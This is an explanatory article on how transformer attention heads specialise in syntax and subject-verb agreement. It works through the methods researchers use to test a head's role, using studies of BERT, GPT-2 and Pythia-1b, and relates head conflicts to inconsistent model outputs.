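# Specialised attention heads for syntax, names and cross-sentence links, and how conflicts between them make language models inconsistent

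## What an attention head computes and how researchers find out what it does

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. For each word in a text, a head selects some of the earlier words and copies information about them to that word's position, where later parts of the network can use it. Pythia-1b, a small open model that researchers often study, has 128 heads. Some heads specialise in tasks such as bringing a verb information about its subject, copying names, or linking a pronoun to somebody in an earlier sentence.

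Specialisation among attention heads may explain why language models are inconsistent. If one head does most of a task, the model can get that task wrong when the head responds weakly or when other heads push the output towards a different answer. Judging how much inconsistency this explains requires knowing what each head computes and how strong the evidence is for its claimed role.

### From text to scores

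A language model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which are the only parts that move information between token positions, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

Neither heads nor MLPs overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a component writes there stays until a later component cancels it. If one ignores a rescaling step, as most analyses do, a layer changes the vector $x$ at one position like this, with the MLP working on the sum that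 the heads leave behind:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h + \text{MLP}$$

The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so one head can raise a score that another lowers. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L13H7 means layer 13, head 7. The same label in two different models refers to unrelated heads.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. That sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Most experiments on heads use this logit difference as their metric.

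*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how models predict the verb after "The key to the cabinet" (which takes "is") and "The keys to the cabinet" (which takes "are"). The rest of this section uses this pair of prompts as its example. The prompts differ in one word, and the model has to predict the verb at "cabinet", three positions after that word. An MLP at "cabinet" has no access to "keys", so at least one head has to carry the subject's number to that position.

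### One head, step by step

The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head has four matrices of its own, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training sets and which then stay fixed. At every position $j$ the head uses the first three to turn the residual stream vector $x_j$ into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

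$$q_j = x_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

To find out how strongly position $i$ should read from position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results). It divides by the square root of $d$, the length of these vectors. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large ones would stall training. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

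$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Finally the head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by its output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Small numbers make this easier to follow. Shorten the plural prompt to three words, "keys to cabinet", and let the vectors have four entries, so that $\sqrt{d} = 2$. The head is working at "cabinet", where its query is (2, 1, 0, 0). Suppose also that the first entry of each value vector records grammatical number, with +1 for plural, −1 for singular and 0 for neither, and that the other entries are zero. (The word "keys" and the key vectors have nothing to do with each other.)

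| Word | Key vector | Dot product with query | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Number in value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | +1 |
| to | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | −1 |

The weighted sum is 0.67 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.24 × (−1) = 0.43, so the head's output is plural, but only moderately, because about a quarter of its attention went to a singular noun. If the output matrix and the unembedding together turn each unit of plural into +2 on the logit of "are" and −1 on the logit of "is", the head adds 0.86 to "are" and subtracts 0.43 from "is", which moves the logit difference 1.29 towards "are". If we replace "keys" with "key" and keep the weights the same, the sum becomes −0.91, which moves the difference 2.73 towards "is".

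Real heads use longer vectors, with 64 entries in the original transformer. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values to save computation. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) notes that the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families do this. Each head still has its own query and output matrices.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in two pairs. The query and key matrices, which researchers call the QK circuit, together determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices, called the OV circuit, together determine what the head copies from those positions and how that affects the attending position.

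In the toy head, the QK half gave "keys" a weight of 0.67 because it was a noun in roughly the right place, and would have given "key" the same weight. The OV half copied the information that the noun was plural. So a head can fail by copying a useless property from the right word or by copying the right property from the wrong word.

The separation is clean in the algebra, but a head's weight on "keys" still depends on the other words it can attend to. Attention weights sum to 1, so every word added to a prompt takes some share, however small, from the others.

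What a head does also depends on which words it can attend to. The 2017 transformer was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every position could attend to every other, including later ones. In the decoder, a mask set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights after the softmax were zero. GPT-style models keep only the decoder, and nearly all current chat models descend from them. BERT, the model in which researchers did much of the early work on grammatical heads, is an encoder. A BERT head at "cabinet" can therefore attend to the later word "are", while a GPT head at the same position has to help predict it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave BERT out of their survey, *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, because they consider many conclusions about it outdated. Excluding it seems a little harsh, since the formulas are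 identical and BERT shows what kinds of pattern a head can learn. But a head in BERT is not evidence that GPT-2 or Llama has a matching one.

### Five ways to test what a head does

The easiest test is to look at the attention weights. In an appendix, Vaswani and colleagues plotted two heads in the fifth of six encoder layers whose attention from the word "its" was sharply focused on other words in the sentence. They described the heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", or working out what a pronoun refers to. They were right to hedge, because the weights reveal only the QK half of a head. In the running pair of examples, a head at "cabinet" that puts most of its weight on "keys" is a good candidate for carrying number. But its weights could be identical for "key" and "keys", and it might be copying the topic of the sentence, or something that a later layer cancels. Kadem and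 Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat weights as a source of hypotheses that only intervention can confirm, though researchers have long disputed whether even that gives the weights too much credit.

Researchers can study the OV half of a head by projecting the head's output onto the vocabulary. They multiply the output by the unembedding matrix, as if the head were the last component of the model, and see which tokens' scores rise most. A head that promotes "are" and "were" after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" and "was" after "The key to the cabinet", looks very much like an agreement head. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, still class this evidence as correlational, because the method assumes that the middle of the network uses the same coordinates as its end. The method can also miss a head. If a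 head writes only a "plural" signal, which an MLP then converts into a preference for "are", the head's projection might show no verbs.

Ablation is the first test that interferes with the model. The researcher deletes a head's output, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over many texts, and measures the damage. Yao and colleagues turn this into a score. Their agreement gap $G$ is the average logarithm of how much more probable the right verb is than the wrong one. For Pythia-1b at the end of training it is 3.48, which makes the right verb roughly thirty times as probable. A head's necessity is the share of the gap that vanishes when its average output replaces the real one:

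$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}$$

If ablating some head cut the gap from 3.48 to 0.70, its necessity would be 80%.

That would prove the model was using the head on these prompts, but not that the head carries grammatical number. Ablation removes everything the head was writing, so agreement could suffer because the model no longer has the information that "keys" is a noun, or that the text is in English. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper, records a further objection, that replacing a head's output with either zeros or an average pushes the model too far from any state it would reach on real text. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because another head may have compensated for the loss.

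Activation patching deals with the first of these problems by replacing the head's output with its output on the other prompt. Run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and store what the head writes at "cabinet". Then run it on "The key to the cabinet", but put the stored output in place of the head's own. Both runs involve English, a noun and a cabinet, so a head that responds only to those things writes the same vector either way and the swap does nothing. Any shift from "is" towards "are" has to come from the difference between one key and several. Yao and colleagues call the result sufficiency:

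$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{key}} - G_{\text{keys}}}$$

Here every $G$ measures the preference for "is", so $G_{\text{keys}}$ is negative. With gaps of 3.5 and −3.5, a patch that brought the gap to −1.4 would score 70%, and one that left the model with no preference between the verbs would score 50%. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) uses the same kind of swap to compare agreement heads across languages.

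*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes many pitfalls of patching, including that the results depend on the direction of the patch. If two heads can each do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring either one in a broken run brings the behaviour back. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one removes the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism.

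The results also depend on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can still mislead when a patch merely damages the model. The run being patched starts out favouring the wrong verb, and general damage weakens that preference, which looks like a partial repair.

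Patching heads one at a time also doesn't show whether a later head would have the same effect if an earlier head it reads from had changed. When researchers patch the earlier head, the later one recomputes its output, and when they patch the later head, the earlier one stays as it was. Descriptions of circuits (sets of heads and neurons that together do one task) usually assume that the later head's effect would be the same. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) studied pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten times as visible when they patched both at once.

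Kadu and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on two connected heads in GPT-2 small that help it choose the right name in a sentence. When they held the later head's output fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring, but it covers only one much-studied connection in a small, old model. They call the result exploratory, and it may not hold for other pairs of heads.

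Path patching, the most specific of the five tests, isolates a single route through the model. Suppose that swapping the output of an early head changes the predicted verb from "is" to "are". The head might affect the final scores directly, or it might pass the subject's grammatical number to a later head that affects them. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks names, introduced path patching to distinguish them. The researcher swaps the early head's output, freezes every other head at its original value, and records what a chosen receiver would get as input. A final run then changes only that receiver, using the recorded input. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the verb.

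Yao and colleagues use a related method to trace grammatical number from the subject onwards. They alter a neuron at the word "keys", measure the effect on the verb, and repeat the experiment while holding one head's reading from that position fixed. Any part of the effect that disappears must have travelled through that head.

Path patching finds which routes through a model matter on a chosen set of texts, but not what those routes compute. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) state this limit explicitly in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and promote whatever followed it. Even in a very simple transformer, with two layers and no MLPs, the routes in that account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Allowing for some nearly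 equivalent routes raised the figure to 48.6%, so the account was partly right but left about half of the effect unexplained.

All the interventions show what a head does only on the prompts tested. A head that proves necessary and sufficient for prompts like "The keys to the cabinet" may do something else in a question or a table of prices.

### Three things people call inconsistency

People call a language model "inconsistent" for at least three different failings, and attention heads relate to each one differently. The model may give different answers to the same prompt, change its answer when the prompt is reworded but means the same thing, or contradict itself within one text, for example by making Anna the doctor in the first paragraph and the patient in the fourth.

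When a model responds differently to the same prompt on repeated runs, the variation comes mainly from the last step, not from the attention heads. The heads' matrices do not change between runs, so they compute the same weights and outputs each time, apart from rounding. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, the model ends with a list of probabilities, and the software normally makes a weighted random draw from it. If "are" has a probability of 0.8 and "is" has 0.2, about one run in five will print "is" after the same computation. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls the draw by dividing every logit by $T$ before the softmax. Halving $T$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "are" from 0.80 to 0.94. At zero, the software takes the most probable token.

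Even then the output can vary a little. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab that the usual cause is batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tiny differences can flip the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the noise negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The provider may also have replaced the model behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, in which case the heads themselves are different.

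Heads still affect the outcome indirectly, because they help set the probabilities. If the heads that carry number have a strong effect, "are" gets nearly all the probability, and neither the draw nor the rounding makes much difference. If they leave the two verbs close in probability, chance decides which one appears. Once two runs have drawn different tokens, their heads process different text from then on, because the model reads its own output as it goes.

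Rewording a prompt changes the queries, keys and values, so the heads compute something different, and a shift of attention from one word to another could change the answer. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers about ambiguous pronouns depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question. Heads could also play a part in contradictions within a text, since a model writing its fourth paragraph needs some head to retrieve what the first one established about Anna. In both cases, researchers have to intervene on a head to find out whether it is responsible. Sampling could also explain why two wordings get different answers. If each wording is run only once, the answers may differ no more than two answers to the same wording would.

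## Heads whose attention follows grammatical relations

The first evidence that heads specialise in grammar came from attention weights alone. In 2019 several research groups took sentences with known grammatical structure and looked for heads whose attention matched it. Most claims that language models have "syntax heads" go back to these studies. The strength of their evidence depends on how the researchers scored each head and what they compared it with.

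### Grammatical relations and the positional baseline

The studies describe grammar as a set of dependency relations, which are links between a word and the word it depends on, its parent. In "She opened the old cabinet", "She" is the subject of "opened" and "cabinet" is its object, while "the" and "old" both depend on "cabinet". Every word except the main verb has exactly one parent, so the links form a tree. (Linguists call the parent a "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

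Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of the 144 heads in BERT-base as a crude parser. For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention from the head as the word's predicted grammatical partner. They counted how often these predictions matched the annotations of newspaper sentences in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. The method involves no training, so a good score can't come from a classifier that learned the grammar itself.

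But a head can score well without following grammar. A head that always attends to the previous word correctly links both nouns in "the key to the cabinet" to their determiners. It fails on "the old cabinet", where it links "cabinet" to "old", but English has enough short noun phrases for it to score quite well.

For this reason Clark and colleagues compared each head with a positional baseline, the best fixed offset for the relation. BERT's heads can attend forwards, so the baseline for determiners was the rule "the parent is the next word", which was right 51.7% of the time. The best head was right 94.3% of the time. Even if it got every adjacent pair right, it must also have found the noun in at least 88% of the other cases. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stock market", the best head scored 70.4% and the next-word rule 70.2%, so that score is no evidence that the head follows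 grammar.

### Specialists in BERT, but no head that parses sentences

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on the 384 heads of BERT-large, but used different annotated sentences and ignored the direction of each link. The table gives, for each study, the percentage of links that the best head and the best fixed offset found.

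| Relation | BERT-base, best head | BERT-base, fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | BERT-large, fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

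The results for determiners and objects are strong and agree closely, while those for adjectives and adverbs are only a little better than the baseline. The results for subjects fall in between, which is awkward because a verb must agree in number with its subject. However, several heads may share the work of linking verbs to their subjects. If so, the best head's score understates what the model can do.

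With 384 heads, one might score well by luck. Htut and colleagues therefore ran the same search on a BERT with random weights. The best scores were only 12.9% for objects and 12.6% for determiners, so luck clearly doesn't explain the trained model's results. They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained longer on more data and does better on many language tasks. Its best heads scored lower than BERT's, at 69.3% for objects and 74.4% for determiners, so a better model doesn't necessarily have heads that follow grammatical relations more closely.

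Neither study found a single head that captures the grammatical structure of whole sentences. The best overall head in BERT-base identified the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for the next-word rule. Htut and colleagues converted each head's attention weights into a complete tree by choosing the tree with the highest total attention. These trees were barely more accurate than one that links each word to the next, even though the method started from the correct main word.

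Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier that combined all 144 heads and found the right parent for 61% of words. Adding ready-made word vectors raised this to 77%. A classifier that used only those vectors and the distance between words reached 58%, so the attention weights, combined across heads, added a substantial 19 points. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, report from their own experiments on BERT that a single relation can be spread across many heads.

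A specialist also spends much of its time doing very little. In the head that follows objects (L8H10), objects attend to their verbs, but words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token that BERT adds to the end of each text. Clark and colleagues suspect that this is a way of switching the head off when it has nothing to do. In support, they found that small changes in attention to the separator hardly affected BERT's output from the fifth layer on. (They also found a head that links pronouns and other mentions to their antecedents.)

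### Pruning a translation model

These scores don't measure whether BERT needs the heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing this in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, which studies models that translate from English into Russian, German and French. Each model's encoder has 48 heads. They called a head syntactic if it beat the positional baseline for some relation by at least 10%.

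In the English–Russian model, the best head for attending from objects to verbs found 73% of links, against 41% for the baseline. The best head for attending from verbs to subjects found 45%, against 35%. In a second English–Russian model, trained on film subtitles, the subject score was 77%, against 45%. Voita and colleagues suggest that the training text made the difference. About half the subjects in the subtitles are first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with 9% in the other dataset, and a Russian verb often has to change its ending to match its subject. They did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a head would follow a relation closely only when doing so helps the model translate its training text.

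They then pruned the encoder. They multiplied each head's output by a number, called a gate, and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The full model scored about 30 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the score by only 0.15 points. For the subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model.

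Pruning tended to remove the heads with a recognisable function last. When 17 heads were left in the subtitles model, they still covered every function Voita and colleagues had identified: following grammatical relations, attending to neighbouring words, and attending to the rarest word in the sentence. According to Limisiewicz and Mareček, the share of syntactic heads rose from 17% to 40% as pruning removed three quarters of all heads.

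This is better evidence than attention weights alone, because there would have been no reason to keep a head that contributed nothing. But the encoder kept learning while heads were being removed, and a few heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. So the experiment shows that translation benefits from having some head that follows grammar, but not that the original model relied on the particular heads that remained.

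### GPT-2 by layer

Heads in GPT-2 can't attend to later words, so they can only link a determiner and its noun by attending from the noun back to the determiner. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, a 2025 paper on GPT-2 and Pythia, adapts the scoring method for BERT by accepting links in either direction.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied attention in GPT-2 small using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They measured each head's dependency alignment, which is the share of its attention that connects grammatically related tokens. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which received 57% of all attention and seems to serve the same purpose as the separator token in BERT.

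Alignment was highest in the middle layers. Lower layers attended more to determiners and auxiliary verbs, and deeper ones more to subjects. However, the head with the highest alignment, L4H11, attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. Adjacent tokens in these sentences had a 42% chance of being grammatically related, and the head's alignment was 0.42. The chance was 7% at a distance of five tokens and 2% at ten. Across all heads, alignment fell steeply as attention reached further back (a correlation of −0.73). The pattern across layers may therefore largely reflect how far back the heads attend.

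One of the deepest heads, L11H10, looks more promising. It attends from the end of a long noun phrase to the main noun. In one sentence about "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance in another war with Germany", it attends from "Germany" back to "prospects", just before the model predicts the verb. Getting the verb right after "The keys to the cabinet" requires the same kind of link. But Vig and Belinkov found the pattern in the sentences that produced the head's strongest attention, so it isn't clear how often the head does this. They add that most heads showed more than one kind of pattern.

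### Do attention weights show what a model uses?

Apart from the pruning, all of this evidence consists of attention weights. In the same year, *Attention is not Explanation*, by Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, showed that attention weights often don't match other measures of which words matter to a prediction, and that one can often change the weights substantially without changing the prediction.

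Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the claim depends on how explanation is defined. They confirmed that misleading alternative weights can exist, but these did badly in a simple diagnostic test, so the weights a model learns are not arbitrary. Their experiments used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and it isn't obvious how far their results apply to a transformer with hundreds of heads.

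Clark and colleagues wanted to know what BERT had learned. For that purpose, a head that follows a grammatical relation is an interesting discovery even if the model doesn't always use it. But the discovery doesn't help to explain a wrong or inconsistent answer, which depends on what the model does use.

A theoretical result in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the problem worse. The paper studies bracket matching, a task whose structure is fully known. After "[()", the next closing bracket must be "]" because the round pair is already complete. The obvious solution is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket.

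Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers doesn't need such a head. They assumed that the first layer supplies only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Let $s(q, b)$ be the attention score, before the softmax, from a closing bracket $q$ to an earlier bracket $b$. Under mild conditions, the second layer can solve the task perfectly as long as every matching pair satisfies

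$$s(q, \text{open}) - s(q, \text{close}) = c$$

where $c$ may differ between pairs but is the same for every $q$. The value vectors can then make the two halves of a completed pair cancel out, whichever bracket is attending to them. Equal attention to everything meets this condition, since the difference is always zero. At the end of "[()", a head with equal attention adds up the contributions of all three brackets, the round ones cancel, and the remainder identifies "[". An MLP can work out the answer from there. So a head can do essential structural work with an attention pattern that shows no structure whatsoever.

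Training also produced this variety. Small transformers with one head per layer reached at least 97% accuracy, but mostly without attending to the last unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starting points, their attention patterns on one test string differed almost as much as random patterns would (an average squared difference of 2.20 to 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random patterns). When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the set-up.

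Brackets are very different from English, which has no closing word to cancel "cabinet" when its phrase ends. Wen and colleagues also accept that readable patterns can emerge, and say their result doesn't contradict work that traces whole circuits. But the result undermines the assumptions that a head with flat attention is idle and that a model must have a head that visibly attends to the right word.

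### Changing the attention and measuring the damage

The best way to answer the objection is to intervene on the heads. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, with heads grouped by the grammatical route their attention follows. In "He sat on the chair", the standard annotation links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads follow the single link from "chair" back to "sat". Others attend from "on" directly to "sat", which takes two steps in the annotation. The two-step route suits a model that works from left to right, because "chair" hasn't appeared yet when the model processes "on".

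In Llama, the best head for the single link found 31% of cases and the best head for the two-step route found 70%. Many of the two-step pairs are neighbouring words, so Sashida and colleagues repeated the count without neighbours. The two-step score fell to 49%, still well ahead of the single link.

They then took the top 10% of heads for each route and flattened their attention. Each head kept its weight on the first token and spread the rest evenly over the other tokens available to it. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" with a weight of 0.4 on "The" would put 0.15 on each of the other four words. Flattening stops the head from attending to some of these later words more than others, but leaves its value and output matrices unchanged.

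They measured the damage with two benchmarks. BLiMP consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and tests whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict a word that depends on the broader context of a passage. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
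|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single link | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for the two-step route | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

Flattening the same number of random heads caused a smaller drop in every case. Most other relations gave similar results. The exception was parataxis, the loose joining of clauses in sentences like "Just go here, it's simply amazing", where flattening the selected heads had no more effect than flattening random ones. In Llama, the difference between selected and random heads was also smaller on LAMBADA.

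So models do use many of the heads whose attention follows grammar, but it is less certain that they use them for grammar, since the damage to LAMBADA was several times the damage to BLiMP. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gets half of BLiMP right and almost none of LAMBADA, but heads that served only grammar would be unlikely to produce this result. The two-step routes also tend to cover shorter distances, so some of the selected heads may simply attend to nearby words, which is useful for almost everything. Comparing the selected heads with heads that attend nearby but ignore grammar would have been more informative than comparing them with random heads.

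In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied sentences in which a word such as "who" fills a gap later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", whereas "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object such as "her". Using activation patching in Pythia-1b, they found that three heads (L7H5, L7H6 and L9H2) stood out across seven constructions of this kind. They found no such shared set for "any" and "ever", which need a word like "no" or "if" earlier in the sentence.

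When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5, accuracy on the relevant parts of BLiMP generally rose, except where it was already near the maximum. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this improvement. Because strengthening the heads corrected some of the model's mistakes, their normal output must have been too weak for those sentences. This is direct evidence that a weak head can cause a model to answer wrongly. The change also helped with other kinds of grammar, including agreement between a verb and a distant subject. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the three heads may track sentence structure more generally.

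The strength of such a mechanism can vary with the wording. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared sentences like "I know what he looked down and saw", which people accept, with ones like "I know what he hates art and loves", which they find much worse. Language models' preferences matched people's. Interventions showed that both types of sentence engage the same mechanism as ordinary questions with "what", but that the models block it to different degrees depending on the words.

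Models also rely on MLPs to handle grammar. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, measured how ablating single heads and MLPs affected grammatical transformations of sentences. The MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and the heads for 35%. A model can therefore get the grammar wrong even when its heads attend to the right words.

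## How heads carry a subject's number to its verb, and how a nearby noun misleads them

Subject-verb agreement is one of the oldest tests of grammar in neural networks, and in a few small models researchers can now trace how the subject's number reaches the verb. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to identify "keys" as plural, carry that information to "cabinet" and use it to favour a plural verb. Here "cabinet" is an attractor, a noun near the verb that is not its subject and differs from the subject in number. Attractors make both people and language models more likely to choose the wrong verb.

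### From "keys" to "are" in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues found a circuit for these steps in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0. The circuit consists of one attention head, L13H7, and 18 neurons (single units inside the MLPs). Yao and colleagues use the keys and the cabinet only as an illustration. They tested sentences about people, such as "The guard near the doctors", with forms of "be" and "have" as the verbs.

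Ten of the neurons act at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and detect plurals. One in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that are not nouns. So "keys" activates these neurons strongly, but "key" and "quickly" do not. The neurons seem to amplify an existing signal. Yao and colleagues suspect that the MLP in layer 0 creates it, because removing that MLP at the subject did far more damage than removing a later one.

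L13H7 then carries the number to the last position. It reads mainly from the subject, but also from the preposition. Yao and colleagues found that swapping only what the head reads from the subject affected the verb about twice as much as swapping only what it reads from the preposition (0.38 against 0.18). A preposition has no number of its own, so an earlier head must have copied the subject's number there.

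The head uses very little of its capacity for agreement. Its value output is a vector of 256 numbers, and Yao and colleagues trained a search for the single direction in that space that matters most for agreement. Swapping the component along that direction had slightly more effect than swapping the whole head, and swapping the rest of the output had almost none.

The other eight neurons act at the last position, in layers 14 and 15. Three favour the right verb. One of these responds to plural subjects by raising the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowering those of "is", "was" and "has", and the other two respond to singular subjects. The remaining five are anti-agreement neurons, which also respond to the subject's number but push towards the wrong verb. Ablating any one of the five increased the model's preference for the right verb by 2.7% to 7.0%, and ablating all five increased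 it by 24.7%. It isn't clear why training produced them. The preference for "are" is therefore the net result of opposing contributions, even in sentences that the model gets right.

The table shows how necessary each part is (the loss from ablating it) and how sufficient it is (the effect of swapping in its output from the sentence whose subject has the opposite number).

| Component | Necessity | Sufficiency |
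|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit (L13H7 and 18 neurons) | 78% | 83% |
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One direction in L13H7 | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions of L13H7 | −4.5% | −3.3% |

Ablating the whole circuit cut the odds in favour of the right verb from about 32:1 to about 2:1, and swapping the circuit's output made the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the right one. These effects are large for a circuit with only about one six-thousandth as many neurons as the MLPs that Yao and colleagues searched.

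The circuit also works on natural text, with a necessity of 73% and a sufficiency of 82% on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But it failed when an adverb came between the attractor and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand, and they don't present the circuit as complete because a second head, L15H2, carries some of the number. The circuit is best understood as the main route for number in one common type of sentence.

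### How the leading head changed during training

At step 512 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject in 99.0% of test pairs. The behaviour changed little after that, but the heads responsible for it changed a lot. In the table, each head's score is the smaller of its necessity and its sufficiency.

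| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The neurons changed along with the heads. Controlling half of the agreement behaviour from the subject position took about 555 neurons at step 2,000 and about 31 by the end of training. Neurons that had worked with L15H7 gradually came to work with L13H7 instead.

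Yao and colleagues found similar changes in ten separately trained copies of the smaller Pythia-410m. None of the copies had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, and in six the most important head had changed. An accuracy test would have missed almost all of these changes. A finding about "the agreement head" therefore applies to one version of a model, and an updated version could give the same answers using different heads.

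### Why studies disagree about how much one head does

Earlier work on GPT-2 had found nothing like L13H7. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues tested all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by giving each the value it would have had if the subject's number were different. About as many heads pushed towards the wrong verb as towards the right one, and for most sentence types their effects added up to roughly zero. One head, L11H11, helped fairly consistently, but only a little. Finlayson and colleagues thought the effects "may simply be noise".

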